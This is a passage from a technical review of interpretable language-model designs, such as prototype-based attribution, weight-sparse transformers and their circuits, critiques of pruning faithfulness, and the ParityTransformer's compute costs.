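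None of this measures whether PRISM identified the right training text. The 80% figure compares PRISM with itself, and Ley and colleagues say that EK-FAC, whose rankings overlap substantially with PRISM's, is a reference rather than ground truth. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) show why this caution is needed in *Under the Influence*. They trained models with and without the text supporting particular facts, kept the facts learned only with that text, and used K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, to find the ten most influential sentences for each fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of these sentences mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. One would expect the most influential sentences to mention both. The method did much better on some grammatical patterns. A similar retraining test for PRISM would be more informative than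 agreement with EK-FAC, and Ley and colleagues list such studies as future work. They also note that their calculation ignores how retraining would change the layers that decide which prototypes become active.

Fast attribution also doesn't require a special architecture. In *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe RISE, which works on ordinary models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the output layer, the gradient for one position is the product of the hidden state and the prediction error. RISE gets both from an ordinary run of the model and stores compressed versions of them. PRISM's records have nearly the same form, with a few prototype weights in place of the hidden state. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and Xu (2026) test models with up to 70 billion parameters and report queries up to 20 times faster than with LoGRA,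 an earlier post-hoc method. Ley and colleagues timed PRISM only against EK-FAC, so it is unknown whether PRISM is faster than these newer methods.

PRISM also attributes output one token at a time. Ley and colleagues leave open how to combine the per-token scores to reliably identify the training documents behind a whole passage, as a copyright dispute would require.

### Adjusting prototypes to correct answers

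If prototypes carry useful information, changing their weights should improve the model's answers. Ley and colleagues froze the 1.6-billion-parameter model and trained a small linear controller for each benchmark. The controller adds a correction based on the active prototypes to each answer's score.

Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 43.3%. On one question, about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb, the model first chose "white light". The controller suppressed a prototype for colours and boosted two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to "heat". The program also found training passages near the boosted prototypes that explain how a filament turns electricity into heat.

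The gain depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, improved by 6.4 points and the other three by an average of 1.5. These figures leave out three two-option tests on which the controllers gave no consistent improvement. Controllers built on an SAE gained only 0.3 points, but that SAE was trained on 10 million tokens, a thousandth as many as the prototypes. Because every controller learned from labelled questions, some of the improvement may come from ordinary task training. A controller using the raw hidden state would have shown how much the prototypes contributed.

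### Suppressing prototypes

Suppression needs no labelled examples. To reduce sexual content, Ley and colleagues matched each prototype's top tokens against a keyword list and flagged 86 of the 16,384 prototypes. During generation, they subtracted five times each flagged prototype's usual contribution to the logits. A Mistral model rated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without suppression, for sexual content and writing quality, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

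The average content score fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while quality barely changed, from 1.010 to 1.003. Of the 555 texts that originally scored 2, 475 dropped to 0 and none stayed at 2. At twenty times the usual contribution, the content score came close to zero, but the writing got much worse.

The quality result is weaker than it seems. A score of 1 means understandable but awkward, so the text was poor to begin with, and the judge didn't rate whether it still followed the prompt. In one published example, the suppressed model continues a prompt about pornography with a confused passage about Japanese characters, then starts a new document about the economy. Also, about 12% of the 17,170 texts that had scored 0 for sexual content scored higher after suppression, perhaps because the generated text diverged at random.

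Precision is also a problem. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword search flagged some prototypes that represent general language about gender and demographics, and they did not measure how suppression affects harmless text on those subjects. They stress that the method doesn't ban words, but they chose the prototypes by their top words. A natural comparison would be to lower the logits of those words directly, to test whether the prototypes add anything.

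### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Ley and colleagues also tried to add prototypes to an ordinary TinyStories model after training. They froze its layers and trained the prototypes, the output matrix and, in some versions, a small adapter in front of them.

| Model | Loss | R₁ | R₂ | Prototypes' share of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes added, no adapter | 1.227 | 0.358 | 0.271 | 68% |
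| Prototypes added, with adapter | 1.248 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 67% |
| PRISM from scratch | 1.251 | 0.987 | 0.869 | 94% |

The added prototypes contributed to predictions but stayed far from the training text, so their nearest passages would be a poor guide to their meaning. This is good evidence that the layers have to adapt to the prototypes. Developers may not have to start from scratch, though, because the experiment kept the original layers fixed. Further training of the whole model might close much of the difference with less compute.

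Training PRISM from scratch changed its last few layers as well as its output step. In those layers, positions with similar hidden states were much more likely to end up sharing prototypes than in the ordinary model, and the effect grew stronger towards the output. Ley and colleagues propose placing prototypes inside these layers too, so that a person could trace which earlier prototypes activated the ones at the output, but they have not built such a model.

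## Weight-sparse transformers: small circuits at a high training cost

Steerling-8B and PRISM make only the last step before the output readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a training procedure that simplifies the layers themselves by forcing nearly all of a model's weights to zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a person can follow a computation from the input tokens to the prediction.

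A neuron in an ordinary layer might take input from all 2,048 numbers in the hidden state, so training can spread one idea over hundreds of neurons without penalty. When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, every extra neuron uses up connections that could be used elsewhere, which favours giving each idea its own neuron. Zero weights also remove the connections that dense models have between unrelated features. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this the method's big advantage and the expense of training "a terrible cost".

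### Training with most weights at zero

At each training step, the optimiser adjusts every weight as usual. The program then keeps the entries of each matrix that are furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return, because the next step still adjusts it, and a large enough adjustment lets it displace a smaller weight. The share of weights kept starts at 100% and usually falls to its final value over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, that value is about 1 in 1,000. A milder limit on activations allows only a quarter of the units at each stage to be nonzero at once.

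The model keeps one dense part, a table that gives each token a fixed score for every possible next token. The table is easy to interpret because it records only which tokens tend to follow which, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store these patterns.

Gao and colleagues trained the models only on Python code written by two versions of GPT-4. Ten billion tokens of it were deliberately simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, and a typical model has eight layers and a context window of 256 tokens. The models in the main comparison have 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights.

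### Cutting the model down to one task

To find out which parts of a model do what, the team wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways.

For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest part of the model that still works. It treats the model as a network of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, one number in an attention head's internal vectors, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node gets a mask that is either on or off. When the mask is off, the program freezes the node at its average value over the training text, a procedure known as mean ablation. The program then learns the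 masks by minimising

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how heavily each extra node counts. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Afterwards it searches for the number of nodes that just meets a target loss, normally 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuit's size is the number of edges among the surviving nodes, and the model's overall score is the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

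### How the model closes a string

Suppose the code so far is `print("tea`. The next token should be `")`, but it would be `')` if the string had opened with a single quote. The tokeniser treats the opening bracket and quote as one token, either `("` or `('`.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quote. One is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the quote type.

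An attention head in a later layer copies this information from the opening quote to "tea". For this head, each position has a query, a key and a value. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much the first attends to the second, and the head copies the second position's value. The detector neuron supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value. The query at "tea" is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the earlier position with a large key, which is the opening quote. The head copies a positive number if the quote was double, which raises the logit of `")`, and a negative number if it was single, which raises the logit of `')`.

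The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components (the two neurons and two channels of the attention head) have 41 edges to the rest of the model, so most of their connections serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's nodes keep exactly the same meaning across the training text.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This explanation predicts that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment will make the model treat a flat list as nested, and that the model will treat a very long nested list as flat because the extra tokens dilute the average. The team confirmed both predictions, the second on the complete model as well as the circuit.

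Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, but they may use the same averaging trick, or long lists may be difficult for small models. The sparse model's failures closely followed the value of the hidden-state coordinate that holds the average, which is better evidence for the averaging explanation.

These three circuits are favourable examples, because Gao and colleagues chose them for seeming simple. They spent about a day on each and could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

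### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues also pruned a dense model with about the same pretraining loss as a sparse one. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Deleting only a task's circuit from the full model badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the difference comes from how the team measured circuit size. They used masks to remove nodes, then counted all the nonzero weights among the nodes that remained. If 20 neurons take input from the same 20 coordinates, the circuit has 400 edges in a dense model but might have 30 in a sparse one. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but the 16-fold figure doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using fewer or clearer units.

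The team then plotted pretraining loss against circuit size for models of different widths and sparsities. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. A model 3.2 times as wide has about ten times as many possible positions for nonzero weights, so many more arrangements are possible. The same number of nonzero weights is also spread over 3.2 times as many neurons, so each neuron has about a third as many connections. Wider models therefore have a better capability-interpretability frontier, the set of best combinations of low loss and small circuits.

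That plot leaves out compute. The wider model has ten times as many entries in its matrices, and current hardware still spends time processing most of the zeros. Training on more text helped less than widening the model. It lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. In Steerling's scaling experiments, by contrast, more text improved the match between concepts and their labels.

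The frontier also covers only a narrow range of model sizes. Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and they repeat this in their ICML 2026 version. Barez and colleagues still listed it as a challenge in November 2026. In existing models, circuits for harder tasks already spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other jobs. One proposed remedy is to widen the models from thousands of units to millions, as in large SAEs. But even if every node had a clear meaning, a complex behaviour in a capable model could need a circuit too large for a person to read.

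### Why the training is so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is far more than the ParityTransformer's multiplier of 8 to 14. They don't break the range down by model size, so it is unclear whether the multiplier rises as models grow.

Much of the extra training compute is due to the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights don't form. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for such blocks, and about 60 trillion in its other units. A programmer can leave the zeros in and use the fast units, but at the highest sparsity this wastes about 999 of every 1,000 multiplications. Skipping the zeros means using the slower units, and in the team's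 tests this was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Training also requires computation and memory that sparsity doesn't reduce. The program must compute an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros, because any zero might become nonzero again. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and the model is denser for much of training. Better software could reduce this overhead. But Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring for routing each number separately takes up space that could otherwise hold arithmetic units.

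In a forum summary of the paper, Leo Gao (2025) says developers are unlikely ever to train leading models this way. The goal is instead a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND rule. A hundred times that compute would be roughly 400 times what Steerling-8B used, although newer training methods could reach GPT-3's level with less.

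### Does the full model work the same way?

A circuit explains a model only if the full model performs the task in the same way as the circuit. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested this on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights.

Drori mostly reproduced the main result, despite counting nodes instead of edges. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller.

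Drori then used the pruning program to look for a circuit that followed a nonsensical rule. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the next word had to be "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The normal pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The model would not have learned this rule from the stories, so pruning must have created the behaviour by deleting particular nodes.

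Even for sensible tasks, a node could have a different meaning in the pruned model than in the full one. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned model. An attention head that focused on the name in the full model attended evenly to the whole sentence in the pruned circuit, relying on values that were large only at names.

The most damaging test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can get the pronoun right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Both rules work if the two names always differ in gender, as they did in the text used for pruning. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must usually have matched the first name. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and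 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender, so they had isolated the opposite-gender rule instead of the one the full model usually follows.

One cause is that a transformer rescales its hidden state to a standard size before each layer. Deleting most nodes shrinks the hidden state, so rescaling magnifies what remains and can make a minor contribution appear decisive. When Drori held the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They also performed better on same-gender names in the larger model, but worse in a smaller one.

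These results don't carry over directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits. He later conceded that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post was surprised because they had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but agreed that the nodes' behaviour had clearly changed. Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

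Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, acknowledging that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value from some other text. But they argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because forcing a model into unnatural states should hurt it more often than help. This argument would be convincing if the program deleted nodes at random, but an optimiser chooses the deletions and can find the rare combinations that help. Another commenter on Drori's post similarly noted that the program can delete important nodes whose effects cancel out. The suggested remedy is to let an adversary choose which unselected nodes to delete, so that a circuit passes only if it works under the worst choice.

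Nobody has yet repeated the 16-fold comparison with a pruning method of this kind. The objection applies less to the prediction that long lists would fool the bracket counter, because the team confirmed it on the unpruned model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid the problem is to remove a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best guess was that it matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

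To test a guess f, the researchers delete the weight everywhere, restore it only where f applies, and calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_∅ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and L_f is the loss after the partial restoration. A second score, the inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only where f does not apply. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it at "import" and "from" leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The final score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.9 in this example. A weight needs a score of at least 0.75 to count as interpretable. In addition, f must apply to no more than half of the text, since a function that always applies would otherwise get a perfect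 score.

The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The test in the last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text (%) | One new sample (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
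| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The gap between sparse and dense models widens as the test gets stricter, which is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights more meaningful. The sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared only weights with effects of similar size, so the gap exists not only because a single weight in a dense model usually has too little effect to measure. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strict test.

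However, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the test. The researchers' claim that most of the parameters in these sparse models have an explanation is true only because they count the zeros, which need none. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because switching the language model that writes the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though not the order of the four models.

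The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, and few depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens. They couldn't easily express an idea such as "inside an open string", so some weights may have a clear role that this method can't describe. But in one neuron that responds to numbers, the method showed that different input weights handled one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a distinction missing from the label "detects digits".

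### Starting from a dense model

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to overcome the inefficiency of sparse training: finding more efficient methods for training interpretable models, and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

Deleting the less important parts of a finished model doesn't achieve this. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's neurons and checked a well-studied circuit that works out which of two people a sentence refers to. All 26 of the circuit's attention heads survived, but some of their contributions changed sign, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Perplexity was little help in detecting the damage, as it was better than after a random removal of attention heads. In image models, *Sparse but Not Simpler*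 (2026) found that pruned networks seemed to have much simpler circuits until the researchers fixed the rescaling, as Drori had done. The circuits were then slightly larger than those of the original network.

Gao and colleagues leave the dense model unchanged and train a sparse model beside it. Before every attention and MLP step, a small network called a bridge translates the dense model's hidden state into the sparse model's, and another translates back. The training objective penalizes inaccurate translation and poor predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

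Gao and colleagues tried this with one dense model and two sparse ones, each with four layers. In the first sparse model, they changed a coordinate that records the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit through the second sparse model, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The method leaves the dense model's weights unchanged, so its loss stays the same, but it still requires training a sparse model. They suggest limiting the amount of training by covering only a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

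Two hand-picked edits are also weak evidence that the models share a mechanism. They show that the bridge yields a direction in the dense model that affects the right output, but a difference in means can also yield such a direction.

**Sparse attention.** In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) modify the dense model itself, but only its attention. They add a gate to every link between two positions in every head, which either lets information through or blocks it. Further training then minimises the number of open gates while keeping the loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above.

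Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links, so at most positions a typical head copies nothing. OLMo kept 0.44%. The loss limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits. They describe this result as keeping the original loss. However, if the loss exponent from Steerling's next-token models applied here, offsetting OLMo's increase in loss would take about a third more training compute, which is still far less than a hundredfold increase.

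To explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. On a task of copying a letter from earlier in the text, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61. As with the 16-fold result, the number of links fell partly because the sparse models have hardly any left, so the fall in heads is better evidence of a simpler mechanism. The method shows which earlier words a prediction draws on, but the MLPs remain dense, so it doesn't explain what the model does with those words.

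**Sparse Weight Decomposition.** Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

This creates intermediate units. Each reads from a few inputs, listed in A, and writes to a few outputs, listed in B, so researchers can switch the units off one at a time. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's output on a small sample of text.

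Replacing a single matrix took a few thousand tokens in GPT-2, compared with about a million for methods that train a substitute network. The resulting circuits also had fewer edges at the same loss. The pattern held in the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but everything outside the replaced matrix stayed dense.

The harder test was to replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. A model that the team had trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, under 1% of the 2.9 billion used for the model trained from the start, but this doesn't count the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

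On two of four tasks, the sparse-trained and converted models had circuits of roughly similar size. On the other two, deleting the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt its answers or even improved them, so those circuits weren't necessary, while the converted model's were. But Yan and colleagues set only about 68% of the weights to zero in both models. OpenAI's most readable circuits come from models with far fewer nonzero weights, and it is unknown whether a converted model could become that sparse without a much higher loss.

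## ParityTransformer: a sparse feature layer in every block

Weight-sparse models take a lot of computing time partly because graphics processors handle scattered weights inefficiently. The ParityTransformer keeps its weights dense and restricts the activations that pass between them. In every block (one attention part followed by one MLP), the MLP receives a few dozen active features out of tens of thousands, rather than the whole hidden state that an ordinary MLP receives.

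### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, had tried something similar on transformers that were already trained. They inserted a codebook, a list of typically 10,000 learned vectors called codes, after each attention head or each MLP. The codebook compares the output with every code, picks the k most similar, and passes on their sum instead of the original. Each code is either on or off, so faint activations can't carry extra information. With eight of 10,000 codes active, a codebook transmits at most 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision holds 16,384. They then trained the whole model further so that it could adapt to the codebooks.

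The largest model was a 24-layer Pythia with 410 million parameters. With eight codes per attention head, its loss on Wikipedia articles was 2.74, compared with 2.41 without codebooks. An ordinary Pythia with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so adding the codebooks raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model by a factor of 2.5. With 64 codes per head, the increase was 0.14 nats.

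Some codes were easy to interpret. One fired on the names of months after a preposition, and another on names beginning with B. When Tamkin and colleagues forced the football codes on throughout generation, the share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 95%, by a keyword count that also treated "goal" and "player" as mentions. But according to the team's summary, Stanford AI Lab's *Codebook Features*, many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance. That model generated text at less than a third of its original speed, or about half with a faster search method.

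### Why a wide layer needs so much memory

A layer with m features in a hidden state of width d stores m × d numbers for the features' directions, and another m × d if it uses separate vectors to detect the features. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 24 blocks, 32,768 features per block add 3.2 billion parameters, and 131,072 features per block add 12.9 billion, for a total of 14.2 billion. Mack and colleagues timed both versions on four H200 processors. The smaller one trained at less than a third of the dense model's speed, and the larger one ran out of memory. However, they tried only the simplest arrangement, which keeps a full copy of the model on each processor.

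Having few active features doesn't solve this, because the processor still has to fetch the directions it needs. PIRAMID, which developed the ParityTransformer, estimates that fetching a number from the processor's main memory takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as one arithmetic operation on it. If a thousand tokens in a batch use the same direction, the processor can fetch it once for all of them. But a rare feature might be active on only one token, so its fetch can't be shared, and a readable model needs a great many rare features.

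### Computing a direction from a number

Mack and colleagues recompute directions as needed instead of storing them. They expect almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions to become readable in training, so they chose one that a processor can recompute.

The recipe starts from the feature's index, written in binary. Each coordinate of the direction depends on a fixed subset of the bits. The coordinate is +1 if an even number of those bits are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. (Parity means whether a number is even or odd.) Dividing every coordinate by √d gives the direction a length of 1.

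Here is an invented version with three-bit indices and six coordinates, before the division by √6:

| Bits checked | Feature 4 (100) | Feature 5 (101) | Feature 6 (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Third | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| First and second | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| First and third | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Second and third | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Features 4 and 5 agree on three coordinates and disagree on three, so their dot product is zero and they are perpendicular. Features 5 and 6 agree on two and disagree on four, so their dot product is (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3. Three bits allow eight features, which is more than the six dimensions, but every pair has a dot product of either 0 or −1/3.

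For example, suppose the hidden state contains only feature 5, with a strength of 3. The model scores each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the hidden state. Feature 5 scores 3, feature 4 scores 0, and feature 6 scores −1 despite being absent. This nonzero score for an absent feature is called interference. If an absent feature's direction had a dot product of 0.9 with feature 5's, it would score 2.7 and be hard to distinguish from feature 5.

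In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which has 2,048 dimensions, the dot product of any two directions is at most about 0.045 in absolute value, but interference from many features can still add up. Each block has 48 active features per token. If 47 of them had a strength of 1 and all pushed the same way, they could shift the score of the 48th by up to 2.1. With randomly mixed signs, the typical shift would be around 0.15.

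The limit of 0.045 is a proven worst case from the theory of error-correcting codes, which provides large sets of bit strings that differ from one another in about half their positions. Mack and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.6 with suggesting the construction. At this width, it can produce about 4.2 million directions from a table of 2,048 rows of 22 bits, which is small enough for the processor's fastest memory. Each of the first 2,048 features is instead a single coordinate of the hidden state.

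### Scoring a tenth of the features

Computed directions save memory, but scoring all of them for every token would still take a lot of arithmetic, so the model searches through a hierarchy. In the three-level version of the small model, each block has 131,072 features. The search begins with the 1,024 single-coordinate features, which the model can score by reading the coordinate values directly, and keeps 16. Each of these has 256 children, so the next step scores 4,096 candidates and keeps 32. The last step scores the 8,192 children of those 32 and keeps 64. In total, the model scores about 13,300 features, roughly a tenth of those in the block.

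A child's index is its parent's index with certain bits flipped. In the example, flipping the last two bits turns feature 5 into feature 6. This flip reverses the same four coordinates whichever feature it starts from. All parents at a given level can therefore share one table of sign patterns, and the scoring becomes a dense matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors.

The flips are random, so a child's meaning need not be a special case of its parent's. A feature can become active only if one of its parents does. If the "hot drinks" feature is inactive, the hidden state may contain no information about hot drinks, or the search may never have reached that feature.

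In early trials, up to 90% of the features stopped firing during training. Mack and colleagues fixed this by comparing each score with the feature's own running average and spread, so that a feature with generally low scores could still be selected when its score was unusually high for that feature.

### What the MLP receives, and what goes around it

In the notation of the first section, an ordinary block computes h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). Leaving out some rescaling, the ParityTransformer computes

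h″ = h′ + MLP(Σ aᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is its strength, and the sum covers only the active features. If a feature doesn't survive the selection, the MLP in that block can't respond to it. A post-hoc SAE offers no such guarantee, because the finished model goes on using its original hidden state, including everything that the SAE reconstructs badly.

The guarantee covers only the MLP. The first h′ in the equation bypasses the feature layer, so whatever the layer discards remains in the hidden state. Suppose "tea" is not selected in block 10. The MLP in that block can't use it, but attention in block 11 can still copy it to another position, a later feature layer can select it, and the output step can use it directly. Mack and colleagues are correct that no hidden channel leads into the MLP's computation, but the claim in their abstract that later computation acts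 only on the surviving features is too broad.

Attention and the MLP's weights stay dense. The team tried putting the feature layer before attention and got a similar loss, but the features seemed harder to interpret. Unlike codes, the ParityTransformer's features have strengths and signs, which may carry information that a description of when a feature fires would miss.

PIRAMID also aims to make the weights sparser within six months, while keeping the training cost at or below its current level, about ten times that of a dense model. It lists attention among the unsolved problems because attention can mix many positions at once, even when each position's features are sparse.

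### From tokens to a compute multiplier

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then measured how much text a dense model of the same shape needed to reach about the same loss. The table covers the two-level versions, which have 32,768 features per block. Its last row is the product of the two rows above it.

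| | 203M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer's loss after 20 billion tokens | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Dense model's loss | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Dense model's training tokens | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of training time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Compute multiplier | 13.8 | 8.1 |

Most of the penalty comes from the extra text the model needs in training. The feature layer makes each token only 22% slower to process in the larger model, but the model learns much less from each one. The time ratio comes from measured running times, so the multiplier compares processor time rather than the number of arithmetic operations.

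The published estimate for 1.3 billion parameters is 8 to 14. The lower end matches the table. Mack and colleagues don't explain the upper end, but they may have multiplied 6.7 by 2.1, the slowdown they measured for the small three-level model, which gives about 14. For the large model they trained, 8 is the better figure.

PIRAMID claims about 130,000 features per block at about 1.5 times the dense training time. Those figures are for a three-level model with 1.3 billion parameters, for which Mack and colleagues report training speed but not loss. In the small model, adding the third level lowered the loss from 3.158 to 3.133 but raised training time from 1.47 to 2.06 times that of the dense model.

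The large ParityTransformer's benchmark scores are about what its loss would suggest. It scores 38.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 37.0% for the dense model. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, it scores 31.1% and the dense model 29.3%. The version the team used for its interpretability tests, trained with the two optional loss terms, scores only 26.4% on LAMBADA.

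### A trend from two sizes?

The multiplier fell from 13.8 to 8.1 as the model grew more than sixfold. Part of this decline would probably continue in larger models, because the work of scoring a fixed number of candidates grows with the width of the hidden state, while the work in the rest of the block grows with the square of that width. But the number of features per block also stayed the same, so the larger model had 16 features per dimension and the smaller one had 32. Keeping the ratio at 32 would make the multiplier fall less.

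The token ratio is harder to interpret because the losses don't match exactly and the two dense models weren't trained on the same kind of schedule. Correcting for either would make the ratio fall more steeply with size. The large model finished its schedule, including the final stage in which the learning rate drops and the loss usually improves. The team stopped the small one before that stage, about a fifth of the way through a 10-billion-token plan. The schedule matters a good deal, since a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model that the team also stopped early needed 6.8 billion tokens, not 3.0 billion, to come within 1% of the ParityTransformer's loss.

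There is also reason to doubt that size caused the fall, because the large ParityTransformer was trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Both models were trained on 20 billion tokens, which is about 98 per parameter for the small one and 15 for the large one. If the design falls further behind the longer it trains, a large model trained on as many tokens per parameter as the small one could have just as high a ratio.

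The design trains successfully at 1.3 billion parameters, and the penalty did not grow sharply between the two sizes tested. Two sizes are too few to establish how the penalty changes with scale, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly and leaves no way to estimate the error. Each point also comes from only one pair of runs. Testing more sizes would be affordable, since the large model took about 160 processor-hours, or about $640.

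Readability doesn't even have two points. Mack and colleagues ran nearly all their interpretability tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model alone.

### Against a dense model with an SAE

Those tests compare the large ParityTransformer with SAEs trained on the dense model with similar loss. The table shows scores for the twelfth of the 24 blocks.

| Test | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
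|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 |
| Automatic descriptions (higher is better) | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The ParityTransformer leads slightly on probing and trails by more on descriptions, even though the optional loss terms help both scores. It also scored far below the Matryoshka SAE on two other tests, 0.060 against 0.398 and 0.001 against 0.275, though SAEBench doesn't recommend those tests for models this small.

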